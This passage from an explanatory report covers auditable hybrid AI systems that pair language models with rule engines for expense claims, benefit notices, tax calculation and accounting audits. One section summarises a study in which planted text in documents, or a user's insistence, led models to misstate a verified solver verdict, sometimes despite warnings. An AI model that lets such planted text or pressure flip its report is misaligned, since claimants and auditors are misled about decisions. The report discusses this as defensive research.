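A log should include abstentions and human overrides, which are easy to leave out. A log of final results doesn't show how often the system failed to decide. If a manager pays a claim that the engine declined, the log should keep the engine's result and the manager's name and reason as separate entries, or a later reader will think that the rules allowed the payment. Overrides also help whoever maintains the rules, because a rule that managers override every week probably doesn't express what the company wants.

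### A declined claim in full

In the expense claims example, a small claim is payable if it has a receipt (Rule 2), and the company refuses any claim without one (Rule 3). An employee files claim 23 for an $86 dinner and attaches the restaurant's booking confirmation.

| Part of the record | Entry for claim 23 |
|---|---|
| Source documents | the claim form and one attachment, filed on 14 October 2026, with a fingerprint of each file |
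| Extracted facts | amount: $86 (form, line 4); date of dinner: 2 October 2026 (form, line 2) |
| Extraction | name and version of the language model; version of its instructions |
| Rules | rule base version 7, in force since 1 July 2026; the date of the dinner determines the version |
| Engine | name, version and settings of the solver |
| First result | undetermined, because no fact states whether there is a receipt; passed to a clerk |
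| Human decision | 15 October: accounts clerk R. Lindqvist enters "claim 23 has no receipt", because the attachment shows a booking but no payment |
| Second result | not payable |
| Rules and facts used | Rule 3 and the clerk's entry |
| Override | none |
| Notice | the exact text sent to the employee, with the time |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches.

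An auditor can work backward from the result. The result depends on Rule 3 and the clerk's entry, so the auditor compares Rule 3 with the written policy and opens the attachment to check the entry. The amount didn't affect the result, so the auditor doesn't need to check it. If the employee later finds the receipt, the company changes one fact and reruns the case under version 7, even if version 8 has since replaced it.

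The result depends on a clerk's reading of a document, and no logical proof supports that reading. If the record left out the system's abstention and the clerk's name, a reader would assume that the system itself had established that the receipt was missing.

### Conflict sets and proofs

An auditor may not want to trust the engine, because it is a complicated program that may contain bugs. Solvers can produce two kinds of evidence that an outsider can check independently.

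A conflict set, or unsat core, consists of the opposite of the result and the rules and facts that contradict it. It is minimal if taking out any one member removes the contradiction. For claim 23, a minimal set has three members:

- Rule 3: a claim without a receipt is not payable.
- The clerk's entry: claim 23 has no receipt.
- The opposite of the result: claim 23 is payable.

Anyone can see that these three rules conflict without reading the others or knowing how the solver searched. This saves a lot of work when a rule base has more than a thousand rules, as some machine-drafted ones do.

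A case can have several minimal conflict sets. Suppose the company also refuses claims filed more than 90 days after the purchase, and the employee filed this one after 104 days. Either the missing receipt or the delay is enough to refuse the claim. If the solver stops at one conflict set, the notice may mention only the receipt. The employee then finds the receipt, files again and gets a second refusal. To find the other reason, the system can remove Rule 3 and run the test again.

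When dozens of rules interact, a person may not be able to see the clash by reading the conflict set. The solver can then write out a proof, a list of small steps that each follow from earlier lines by a fixed pattern. The proof for claim 23 has two steps:

1. Rule 3 means that claim 23 either has a receipt or is not payable. It has no receipt, so it is not payable.
2. "Not payable" contradicts "payable".

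A separate program, the checker, can verify every step. It doesn't have to search, so it can be much simpler than the solver. The auditor can also get it from a different supplier. If a bug led the solver to a false result, the checker will find a step that doesn't follow. For an "undetermined" result, the checker only has to confirm that the solver's two example situations fit all the rules and facts.

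Neither the conflict set nor the proof shows that the rules or facts were right. Both would be the same even if the written policy accepts a bank statement for sums under $100, or if the clerk overlooked a receipt on the second page of the attachment. They let the auditor check the logic quickly and spend more time on the policy and the documents.

### When the language model misreports the result

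In many hybrid systems, a language model turns the engine's result into a message for the user. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) measured how often the message contradicts the result.

Researchers generated small logic formulas, used a solver to decide whether each could be satisfied, and confirmed every verdict by a second method. They then gave five open language models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the question, the formula, the confirmed verdict and an explanation of what each verdict would mean. Each model had to explain the result and finish by stating the verdict and the conclusion. The models had nothing to work out, because the answer followed directly from the text they were given.

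Without interference, the models gave the wrong conclusion in only 4 of 240 runs, all with Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and Deng then planted misleading text in the formula or in a note beside the verdict, as someone who controls a document the system reads might do. The conclusion flipped in 61% of 480 runs, with rates ranging from 28% for Qwen-2.5-14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20B. Even without a direct order, it flipped in 71% of runs when the note contained a claim that others had already confirmed the opposite conclusion and a polite request to phrase the summary accordingly.

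Warning the models that the formula and notes were untrusted reduced the overall rate to 14%. Planted text written to get around the warning succeeded in 43% of runs in one version and 22% in another.

Ordinary disagreement from a user also swayed some models. In a separate test, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and reached the opposite answer, much as an employee might insist to a claims department that the booking confirmation is a receipt. Llama then contradicted the verified verdict in 62% of 40 runs, Qwen in 23% and Gemma-3-12B in 17%. gpt-oss never did, although it was the most susceptible to planted text, so a builder has to test for both planted text and user disagreement.

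In more than half of the flipped answers, the language model reported the solver's verdict correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A monitor that only compares the reported verdict with the stored one would miss these errors. To catch them, it would also have to check the conclusion, and a program that can do that already has the correct conclusion. Huang and Deng therefore recommend that the program print the conclusion. For claim 23, it could fill in a template to read "Your claim is not payable because it has no receipt." The language model could still explain how to file again, as long as it cannot alter that sentence.

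The rates come from small models and abstract formulas, and the strongest current models may do much better. But claimants write or choose many of the documents in a claim, and they gain if the system misreads those documents. Printing a fixed sentence also takes very little work, so a builder has no reason to wait for better figures.

### Whether a notice meets the statute

In the public sector, the notice of a decision has legal force. When a California county ends a person's food aid under the CalFresh program, it must send a notice explaining the legal basis, which the person needs in order to appeal. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, by Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), describes a system that checks the notice rather than the decision.

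Either a decision or the reason given for it can be wrong when the other is right. A county may correctly end a person's benefits because their income is over the limit, but give as its reason that they receive unemployment benefits, which does not by itself disqualify them. It may also cite the income limit correctly but add up the person's income wrongly.

The study's main example is a man in San Diego County who lived alone and earned $12 an hour for 14 hours a week. The county converted this to $728.11 a month and added $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41. It ended his food aid and gave excess income as the reason in its notice. OpenAI's o1 model translated the regulation and the notice's reasoning into logic, and the researchers added the facts from his appeal record. The solver found no contradiction among these, which Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla take to mean that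 the notice can justify the decision. When they changed the outcome to "eligible" and left the notice unchanged, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income provision involved.

They tested 50 appeal cases this way, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The system accepted every original and rejected every reversed version in four of the five categories. For student status, it was right 90% of the time. It was less precise about which provision was at stake. Its F1 scores, which fall when a system misses the right provision or names extra ones, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. The system consistently named the expected provision, so the low scores mostly reflect extras. At 0.51, about two out of three named provisions would be extras, and a lawyer would have to sort through them.

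The high accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reversed outcome is easy to detect. In the San Diego case, the regulation and the man's income already rule out "eligible", so the solver would have found a contradiction whatever the notice said. The original cases also pass too easily, because the system only checks whether the law, the facts, the notice and the outcome are consistent with one another. A notice that gave "you receive unemployment benefits" as the reason would probably pass too, because nothing in the regulation contradicts it.

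A stricter test would check whether the law and the facts stated in the notice entail the outcome. The poor notice would then fail, because the solver could produce a case in which somebody receives unemployment benefits, has a low total income and is eligible.

The San Diego case also shows why a notice should include figures. The appeal record lists two monthly income limits for one person, $1,354 under the ordinary rule and $2,082 under a broader category of eligibility. The man's income was over both, but the reason quoted from the notice includes neither. Someone with an income of $1,800 could not tell from the same wording whether the county had used the right limit. The man also testified that somebody had told him his unemployment benefits would not count. An engine's trace contains the limit and each income amount, so a program could print them in the notice and the person could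 see what to dispute.

### Agentic Redux and its ledger

When several agents work on the same accounts, the record must also show the order of their actions and what data each decision used. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proposes a design for this called Agentic Redux, with working code for medical billing and for disclosing software security flaws.

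The billing example concerns drug tests under Arizona's public health insurance program. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive test can have three detailed tests in 90 days. A patient who has gone 30 days or fewer can have one every seven days. Sterling describes a patient, David, who starts in the first group and has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March, a quick test detects opioids, and his clinic orders a detailed test to confirm it. The positive result moves David into the stricter group, so the insurance won't pay for a second detailed test that week. A billing agent using data from before the positive result would wrongly conclude that the insurance will pay for the test.

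Agentic Redux prevents this by not letting any agent change the shared data. Each agent sees only the part it needs and sends proposed changes to a "meta-agent", which despite its name is an ordinary program. The program works out what the data would look like after a change and checks the result against a list of rules. It makes the change if every rule holds, and otherwise rejects the proposal or passes it to a person. It handles one proposal at a time, so it always uses current data. Each decision adds one entry to an append-only ledger, a log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

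Sterling proves two main results about this design. First, if the data satisfy the rules at the start, they still satisfy them after every change, whatever the agents propose. This holds because only the central program can change the data, and it does so only after testing the outcome. Second, the ledger gains exactly one entry for each decision, and nothing later alters that entry.

Like Greenlight's proofs, these guarantees assume that the rules express the real policy and that the facts are true. The first guarantee no longer holds if a human supervisor approves a change that breaks a rule. Sterling warns that real software has bugs and recommends a second layer of monitoring. The ledger is append-only in the mathematical model, but an administrator may be able to edit the file on a real server. Builders can make such edits detectable by including a fingerprint of the previous entry in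 each new one.

The ledger also omits two parts of the approval record described in the paper's introduction: the new data and a proof that the rules hold. Under the formal definition, an entry contains only an identifier, a time, the outcome, the proposed action and, for refusals and referrals to a person, the first rule that failed. An auditor could rebuild the data by replaying every approved action from the beginning, but would need the starting data and the exact version of the program, which the entries also omit. Because checking stops at the first failed rule, the entry for a claim with two defects shows only one. Anyone who adopts the design should add the missing items, along with the sources of the facts.

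### What the law and official guidance ask for

Regulators mostly ask for records, documentation and human control without saying how a system should reason. None of the main texts on AI in regulated work, banking or auditing requires an exact reasoning engine.

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance or determine eligibility for public benefits, but not systems that check ordinary expense claims. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Organizations that use such a system must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Developers must also prepare technical documentation, and Article 14 requires that people can understand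 the system's limits, interpret its output and override or stop it. A 2026 amendment postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

A direct-answering system can meet the logging duty, because a log has to record events but not explain them. A trace helps more with human oversight, since a reviewer can see which rule or fact to question. It also helps with Article 86, which lets people affected by many high-risk decisions ask for the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. But a trace does not ensure oversight if the reviewer has two minutes per case or no authority to disagree.

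**US banking guidance** on model risk, as worded, covers neither part of a hybrid system that pairs an AI agent with a rule-based reasoning engine. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, describes how banks should test, monitor and document their models. Its definition of a model excludes "deterministic rule-based processes and software" with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new. Even where the guidance applies, it is not enforceable, and it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The footnote says banks should still choose suitable controls for the excluded tools, and supervisors can act against unsafe practices.

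Banks should still expect questions about their agents. One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has given its examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents that work on credit decisions and payments. The framework has separate parts on human control, testing, and documentation and auditability (OCC, 2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own playbook. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that it contains questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. A bank that can produce a complete record for any decision an examiner picks will be well prepared for either.

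**Canada's *Guideline E-23*** (2025), from OSFI, the federal supervisor of banks and insurers, has a broader scope and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It defines a model as anything that applies "theoretical, empirical, judgmental assumptions or statistical techniques" to data to produce results. A rule base contains a judgmental assumption if someone chose one reading of a vague term, so the guideline probably covers the engine as well as the language model. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the guideline applies regardless of the technology and prohibits no approach.

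A Canadian institution must keep an inventory entry for every model with more than negligible risk, listing the model's version, reviewer, approver, data sources, approved uses, limitations and next review date. Its documentation standards should also cover which experts contributed their judgment and how that judgment affects the results. A rule base that stores each disputed reading with the name of the person who chose it already has much of this information. According to a letter about OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, an institution that buys a system must make sure that the vendor supplies adequate documentation, even if the vendor is unwilling.

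The inventory describes models rather than individual decisions, so an insurer could keep it perfectly and still be unable to explain why it declined a particular claim. Guo and colleagues make the same criticism of two general standards for managing AI, the US NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Compliance with either can show that an organization has a process for managing risk, but not that a given decision was correct. A trace with its facts and sources fills part of that gap, although the Canadian guideline doesn't require one for each decision.

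**Audit standards** govern the auditor's working papers, not the client's system. The international standard, ISA 230, and the US standard for audits of listed companies, AS 1215, set nearly the same test. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the papers what work the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. AS 1215 also requires the papers to show who did the work and who reviewed it.

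If an audit firm uses an agent to test ledger entries, those tests belong in the firm's working papers too. An engine's check is easy to document because the next auditor can run it again and get the same result. A language model's judgment that an entry "looks reasonable" takes more explanation, and a person will usually have to review it and record why they agreed. A trace in the client's records is evidence of how the system applied the rules, but the auditor still has to establish that the receipts are genuine and the dinners took place.

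The texts also set different retention periods. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, whereas US audit firms must keep their papers for seven years. A company that deletes its logs after six months may comply with the AI Act but have no logs to show an auditor who asks about an older claim.

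## What the evidence shows in tax and accounting

Tax is a good field for comparing hybrid systems with direct answering, because the right answer is often a single number. Most of the comparisons use SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), a collection of simplified US tax statutes and invented cases that its makers translated into Prolog by hand. In 276 of the cases, the question is whether a statement about the law is true, and in the other 100 it is how much tax somebody owes.

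*DeonticBench* (2026), a wider test collection that includes SARA, shows what a tax rule looks like in Prolog. A surviving spouse pays 15% on the first $36,900 of taxable income (`TI`). The next line of the rule covers income up to $89,150:

`TI =< 89150 -> Tax is 5535 + 0.28*(TI-36900)`

For a surviving spouse with an income of $60,000, the tax is $5,535 plus 28% of $23,100, or $12,003. Prolog will calculate this correctly every time, but somebody has to enter the income and filing status first.

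### GPT-5 with and without Prolog

Jurayj and colleagues had several language models work out the 100 tax bills and counted an answer as right only if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar. In one arrangement, the model answered directly. In a second, it translated both the statutes and the case into Prolog, and the engine computed the tax. In a third, it received the hand-coded statutes and the five most similar cases with their hand-coded translations, so it only had to translate the facts of the new case. The system abstained if a program failed to run or took more than ten seconds. The team also tried accepting an answer only if two attempts agreed.

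| GPT-5 | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| Direct answering, two attempts agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | $218.64 |
| GPT-5 codes the statutes and the case | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| Hand-coded statutes and examples | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| Hand-coded statutes and examples, two attempts agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

The engine helped most when people had already coded the rules. When GPT-5 had to code them itself, it got 23 fewer cases right than when it answered directly, but the error rate among the answers it did give was 20%, compared with 24% for direct answers.

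Asking the language model twice, a cheaper precaution, cut the errors of direct answering from 24 to 9. The hybrid with hand-coded rules also made 9 errors in a single attempt, but it got 13 more cases right. Some of a hybrid's advantage over a single direct answer therefore comes from being able to abstain, so a fair comparison should let the language model abstain too.

The results also varied widely between models. With hand-coded rules, GPT-4.1 went from 48 right answers to 87, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 74 to 40. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that models like R1, which are trained to reason at length, try to do Prolog's steps themselves instead of copying the format of the examples. OpenAI's o3 is also trained to reason at length, but it improved from 56 to 75 when it coded everything itself. A company can't assume that a hybrid that works with one model will work with another.

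### The price of a mistake

Counting errors treats a $2 mistake the same as a $20,000 one. Jurayj and colleagues therefore also estimated a break-even price, the fee that would exactly cover what a firm paid for its system's mistakes. It is the average cost per case, calculated from the correct tax and the system's answer.

| Result | Cost |
|---|---|
| The answer is too high | *ŷ* − *y* |
| The answer is too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of *y* | 0.2 × (*y* − *ŷ*) |
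| The system abstains | $270 |
| Anything else | $0 |

Suppose the correct tax is $20,000. An answer of $26,000 costs $6,000, the amount the taxpayer overpays. An answer of $14,000 costs $1,200, because US law imposes a 20% penalty on a substantial understatement. An answer of $16,000 costs nothing, because the shortfall is less than $5,000. An abstention costs $270, which is what the average American spends on filing a return. A system that always abstained would therefore have a break-even price of $270. GPT-5's direct answers have a break-even price of $299, so by this measure they are worse than using no system.

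The paper's text gives $15.78 as the lowest price and attributes it to the system that requires two attempts to agree, but the results table lists that price for the single attempt. The table fits the formula. With a single attempt, five abstentions in 100 cases add $13.50 to the average, and nine errors account for the remaining $2.28. With two attempts, ten abstentions add $27.00, and six errors again account for $2.28. The second attempt therefore added $13.50 to the average through five more abstentions, and the three errors it removed had apparently cost nothing.

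The formula favors systems that understate tax. A system that set every bill $4,000 too low would break even at $0, although its customers would still owe the money. The formula also omits the work of coding the statutes by hand. A few large mistakes can dominate the average, so the 90% interval for direct answering is wide, at about $11 to $588, and slightly overlaps the hybrid's interval of about $5 to $26. The evidence that the hybrid is cheaper is therefore weaker than the two prices suggest.

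### Memorized cases and changed numbers

SARA has been public since 2020, so language models may have seen its cases in training. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues tested for this in *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) with a multiple-choice quiz. Each question offered the original text of a SARA case, three copies with a few words replaced by synonyms, and "none of these". A model that had never seen the case should do no better than chance at picking the original.

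The researchers corrected the scores for guessing and for a model's preference for certain answer positions, so 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. Gemini 3 Pro scored over 90%, GPT-5.2 between 64% and 73%, and GPT-4o between 25% and 29%. These scores may overstate memorization somewhat, because a good model might pick out the original wording by its style. For example, "no other taxpayer" sounds more natural than "no additional taxpayer", although the researchers tried to choose synonyms that would not stand out.

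The team then changed the numbers in the statutes, in both the English and the Prolog versions, and changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30%. They ran the altered Prolog programs to get the new correct answers. For questions without arithmetic, such as whether a child counts as a dependent, they only reworded the cases. In the hybrid, the language model translated the case and Prolog applied the hand-coded rules. These are the average percentages of right answers across 12 models:

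| Questions | Direct, original | Direct, altered | Hybrid, original | Hybrid, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 58 | 50 | 83 | 80 |
| True or false, with arithmetic | 93 | 78 | 94 | 92 |
| True or false, without arithmetic | 89 | 88 | 79 | 79 |

The 15-point fall in direct answering on the true-or-false questions with arithmetic looks like a sign of memorization, though the new questions may also be harder. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest quiz score, fell from 99% to 75%, while GPT-4o, which had the lowest, stayed at 80%. The false statements in the new questions give an amount within about 1% to 5% of the correct one. A model that estimates roughly could spot a much larger error but not one this small.

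The averages for tax owed include some old models that could hardly do the task. GPT-4o got 10% of the original bills right when answering directly and 82% with Prolog. Newer models gained much less from Prolog. On the original bills, GPT-5.1 scored 82% directly and 83% with Prolog, a gap of about one bill if the set matches the 96-bill version of SARA described in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025). The gap was larger on the altered bills, where GPT-5 scored 74% directly and 89% with Prolog, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 73% directly and 81% with Prolog.

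On questions without arithmetic, where exact calculation doesn't help, the hybrid lost about ten points. A likely cause is the translation into Prolog, a step that a model reading the English text doesn't need. SARA's Prolog has a fixed vocabulary with its own conventions. In a "daughter" relation, for example, the child has to come first and the parent second. If the language model reverses them, Prolog treats the parent as the child. If the model leaves a fact out, Prolog treats that fact as false.

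### What the hybrid receives in advance

The test with altered numbers gives the hybrid an advantage. The researchers gave it the altered rules already written in Prolog and used the same rules to compute the correct answers, so it could lose points only by mistranslating the case or failing to run. The model that answered directly had to read the altered statute, apply it and do the arithmetic.

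If somebody had misread the statute when coding it, the answer key would contain the same error. The hybrid would reproduce the error and be marked correct, while a model that read the statute correctly would be marked wrong. In a real tax office, somebody also has to update the code when the law changes, and the test doesn't cover the mistakes they might make. The results show that a hybrid handles new numbers well once it has correct rules, but not that it handles a new law better.

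Kordjamshidi and colleagues also understate the earlier study's results. In their summary, the column for Prolog with hand-coded rules lists GPT-5 with 50 right answers and 2 wrong ones. In Jurayj and colleagues' tables, those numbers are for a stricter method, which accepted an answer only if the program with hand-coded rules agreed with one written entirely by GPT-5. The column contains the same error for all five models.

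| Model | Direct answering, right | Column for hand-coded rules, right | Hand-coded rules in the original study, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 50 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 38 | 87 |
| o3 | 56 | 68 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 | 9 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 19 | 40 |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that the earlier hybrids gave no more correct answers than direct answering, but they relied on incorrect figures. The correct figures show that the hybrid with hand-coded rules did better than direct answering for four of the five models. The error does not affect their own experiments, which they ran separately.

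### One program for every tax return

Both SARA studies used models that newer ones now outperform, and SARA's cases are much shorter than a real tax return. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on returns that accountants wrote for TaxCalcBench, a public test. It compared having the model answer directly with having it write one program that could compute every return.

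Their method follows the layout of the tax forms. Software lists every line of a form, and the language model writes a small function for each line from the official instructions. The system then runs the program on example returns, compares each line with the correct value, and has the model rewrite the function for any line that is wrong. After these repairs, the researchers freeze the program and test it on returns that were not used to develop it.

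One line limits the deduction for state and local taxes. For a married couple filing jointly in 2025, the limit is $40,000, less 30% of any income above $500,000, but never less than $10,000. If the couple has an income of $550,000 and paid $30,000 in state taxes, the limit is $25,000 and they cannot deduct the other $5,000. Such steps are simple, but the longest chain in the test had 30 of them, and a mistake in one can make all the later ones wrong.

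The program has more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a proof-checking language used here mostly as an ordinary programming language. The table shows the share of 2025 returns that were entirely correct.

| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| Direct answering with web search | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Program written in one pass | 95% | 52.5% | 55% |
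| Program after general debugging | 100% | 95% | 92.5% |
| Program after line-by-line repair | 100% | 85% | 72.5% |

This is the best evidence so far that writing rules as code still helps strong models, and it suggests that the code doesn't have to be in a logic language. The program calculates each line in turn without searching for a proof or a contradiction, so a company with a well-defined calculation may get most of the benefit from ordinary software.

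The gap between direct answering and the program probably has several causes. Web search raised GPT-6's score by 28 points, which suggests that it lacked some of the 2025 rules when it answered directly. The two methods may also have been tested on different returns. Han and colleagues report 51 returns, but the percentages for 2025 fit 50 returns for direct answering and 40 for the programs. They did not test a model that writes and runs fresh code for each return, as many agents now do. Such an agent might score much closer to the single program, although an auditor would have to check new code for every taxpayer.

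A program can score perfectly on these returns and still be wrong for other taxpayers. The example returns used for repair reached 93% of the lines on the 2025 forms but only 44% of the branches, the different paths a calculation can take. The test returns reached 73%. For example, the $10,000 minimum in the deduction above matters only to couples with an income above $600,000, so if the program set it at $1,000, every return below that income would still be correct.

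Formal proof can find such errors. The team took 50 lines from a program by Claude Opus 5.5 and had an AI agent either prove that each matched the reference program for all inputs or find an input where they differed. The agent proved 43 equivalent. Six of the seven differences were mistakes by Opus. The seventh was a mistake in the human-written reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. A company replacing old tax software could make the same comparison and would probably find errors in both versions.

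Repair can also introduce errors. For the 2024 forms, GPT-6's first program got every return right, but general debugging reduced its score to 86.3%. GPT-5.5 scored 35.3% on those forms after line-by-line repair, mainly because of an error in the line that calculates the refund.

### Missing and contradictory facts

SARA and TaxCalcBench describe each taxpayer completely and consistently, but real clients leave things out and contradict themselves. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) introduced both problems into SARA cases. They created 78 incomplete cases by removing a necessary amount and 108 contradictory ones by inserting a false statement. They then asked six models for the tax and told them to return nothing if the facts did not determine it.

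In one case, Alice earned $39,212 and filed separately from her husband Bob, so she owed $6,621. When the researchers replaced the amount she earned with a statement that she had an income, GPT-5 mini correctly declined to answer. When they kept the amount and added that Alice and Bob filed jointly, it answered $6,621 and did not indicate that the two statements about filing conflict.

The four models that were most accurate on the original cases almost never gave the original answer when an amount was missing, but they gave it 63% to 76% of the time when the facts contradicted each other. Yet the same models noticed 75% to 83% of the contradictions when asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent. Adding this question as a separate check, and abstaining whenever the check found a contradiction, reduced accuracy on sound cases by at most about five percentage points.

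Sadowski and Chudziak did not test a reasoning engine, and adding one would not automatically solve the problem. An SMT solver would find the conflict if the translation included both statements and the rule base stated that a couple cannot file both jointly and separately. But a language model might translate only one of the statements. Standard Prolog could miss the conflict even if given both, because it does not check whether its facts are consistent and would use whichever rule led to an answer first. A hybrid system could include the separate question as a step before translation, since it takes little compute.

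The study also shows how much a baseline depends on the model's settings. GPT-5.2 came within 10% of the correct tax in only 30% of the original cases because it had to answer without reasoning first. In Kordjamshidi and colleagues' test, where it could reason, it got 73% exactly right. A hybrid will look much better compared with the first result than with the second.

### Totals and signs in company filings

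Public companies in the US file their accounts in a format called XBRL, which labels each number with its accounting concept, period and unit. A program can use these labels to check many of the numbers. For example, if a company reports $60 million in current assets and $45 million in other assets, its total assets should be $105 million, so the program can flag a reported total of $100 million.

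*AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checks like this. Two agents search the filing and the accounting rules, using exact tools to look up and test numbers. If they disagree, a third agent sends them back to investigate. The test used 1,000 known errors in real filings, including totals that did not match their parts and negative values where the rules forbid them. To score a point, a system had to give both the reported number and the correct one.

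| System | Both numbers right |
|---|---|
| One agent with the same tools | 68.6% |
| Exact checks without a language model | 86.7% |
| AUDITFLOW with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% |

The middle row shows that nearly all of AUDITFLOW's improvement over the single agent came from the exact checks rather than from teamwork between agents. Adding three agents to the checks corrected 11 more cases and made one correct case wrong. With three of the other five language models, the full system did worse than the checks alone.

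Language models were more useful when the checks had gaps. On a sample of 300 errors, the researchers used a narrower check for negative values and let the agents report errors the check had missed. Letting Sonnet do this raised its score from 69.7% to 84.3%, but added only two points with the fuller check. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, lost almost nine points when it could add findings to the narrower check. A team with incomplete rules may gain from a strong model's judgment, but a person should review each finding the model adds, because no rule supports it.

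Exact tools also helped newer models that can write their own code. On 100 difficult cases, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 83 right answers to 91 with AUDITFLOW's tools, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 85 to 93. Neither model, with or without the tools, solved any of the seven cases that required adding up figures for parts of a company, such as its divisions.

Every case contained an error, so the study could not measure false alarms. A system that reported errors in sound filings would lose no points.

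*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) reports a larger success on questions about company accounts, but reasoning engines contributed little to it. A language model that received relevant passages from the filings answered 52.4% of the questions correctly. An agent that could also use a calculator, run Python code and search the web reached 90.4%. Adding more than 80 accounting rules, some as simple as the definition of return on assets, raised accuracy to 94.7%.

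AWS's tools had translated the rules into a solver's notation, but VERAFI did not run them in a solver. It put them into the agent's instructions as text, which the agent could ignore. The rules also raised the score by only 4.3 percentage points, as graded by another language model. The study's search scores are consistent with a test of about 21 questions, in which case the gain is less than one question. VERAFI is good evidence that agents need tools for calculation and finding information, but it is not evidence for checking answers with exact logic.

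### What a false alarm costs

In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) measured both missed errors and false alarms. They generated a year of accounts for invented Brazilian companies, including invoices, ledgers, tax filings and scanned documents, and planted errors in them. They charged each system the expected fine for every error it missed and 250 reais for every false alarm, to cover the time spent investigating it.

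For some errors, the expected cost of a miss is the amount at stake, times 1.75 to cover the tax and a 75% fine, times the chance that the tax authority takes action. With R$40,000 at stake and a 15% chance of action, that is R$10,500, as much as 42 false alarms cost. A firm can therefore tolerate quite a few false alarms, as long as it also catches enough real errors.

The team compared agents with a rules program that read the scans through ordinary text-recognition software. With clean scans, the program's average cost was R$108 per company, compared with R$5,699 for the best agent, although the agent started from the findings of a simpler rules program. With noisy scans, the average was R$4,937 for the program and R$5,986 for the best agent. The program's cost rose because it could no longer read the documents reliably, although its rules still worked.

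In a later round with 60 new companies, the team added an agent's findings to those of the rules program. The agent found another 9 real errors and raised 123 false alarms. The combination was slightly cheaper than the program alone, by an average of R$679 per company, because a few of those errors would have been expensive to miss, but the difference could be due to chance. The combination cost more in 45 of the 54 companies where the costs differed. If a false alarm cost more than about R$581, the combination would also cost more on average.

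The same language model was more useful when it only transcribed the scanned pages and the rules program did the checking. This arrangement cost less than the combination for 54 companies and more for none. Most hybrids aim for this division of labor.

Fixed rules had trouble with unfamiliar wording. Theodoro and Theodoro rewrote some documents after they had finished the rules, and an agent then did better than the program. Its whole lead came from 15 errors involving delivery stamps that spelled out the month, a date format the program could not read. The agent found all 15 and the program found none. Without those errors, the agent cost slightly more than the program, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the format to the program would be easy, but somebody has to notice the problem first. The agent found only 20 of 45 errors of three other kinds, where the new wording required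 an understanding of meaning.

The data is artificial, and people who know which errors they will plant can write unusually good rules to catch them. A safeguard on the answer key also failed in the later round, so Theodoro and Theodoro treat those results as exploratory. At least one of the leading agents used a lightweight model, and a stronger model might raise fewer false alarms.

### Keeping a company's books

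Bookkeeping agents have to decide how to record transactions before anyone can check the totals. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 such tasks at ten invented companies. The agents could run code and use accounting software, spreadsheets and company documents. Accountants wrote the tasks and, for each one, listed about 14 things a correct answer had to contain.

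The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the requirements. The most reliable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed only 2.6% of the tasks perfectly in all eight attempts. For 58% of the tasks, no model produced a perfect answer in any attempt. The researchers chose tasks on which three earlier models had done poorly, so agents should do better on everyday bookkeeping. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may be better.

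In 74 failures by the top three models, the agents usually found the right documents but then drew the wrong conclusion, used the wrong figure or dropped a correct result before finishing. Calculation was not the main difficulty. A language model sorted the failures into categories that accountants had helped define, and it attributed none to misuse of a tool.

In one task, a law firm had paid outside lawyers $23,500 for work on a client's case and recorded the money as its own expense. Under an addendum to the client's agreement, the firm should have recorded it as an advance that the client would repay. The agent, using Muse Spark 1.1, never opened the addendum. It compared the ledger of client advances with the main accounts and reported that they matched, since both showed $0.00. The comparison could not reveal the mistake because the $23,500 was missing from both balances.

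Exact checks can catch such an error only if the system has the fact that makes it an error.

| Mistake | When an exact check can catch it |
|---|---|
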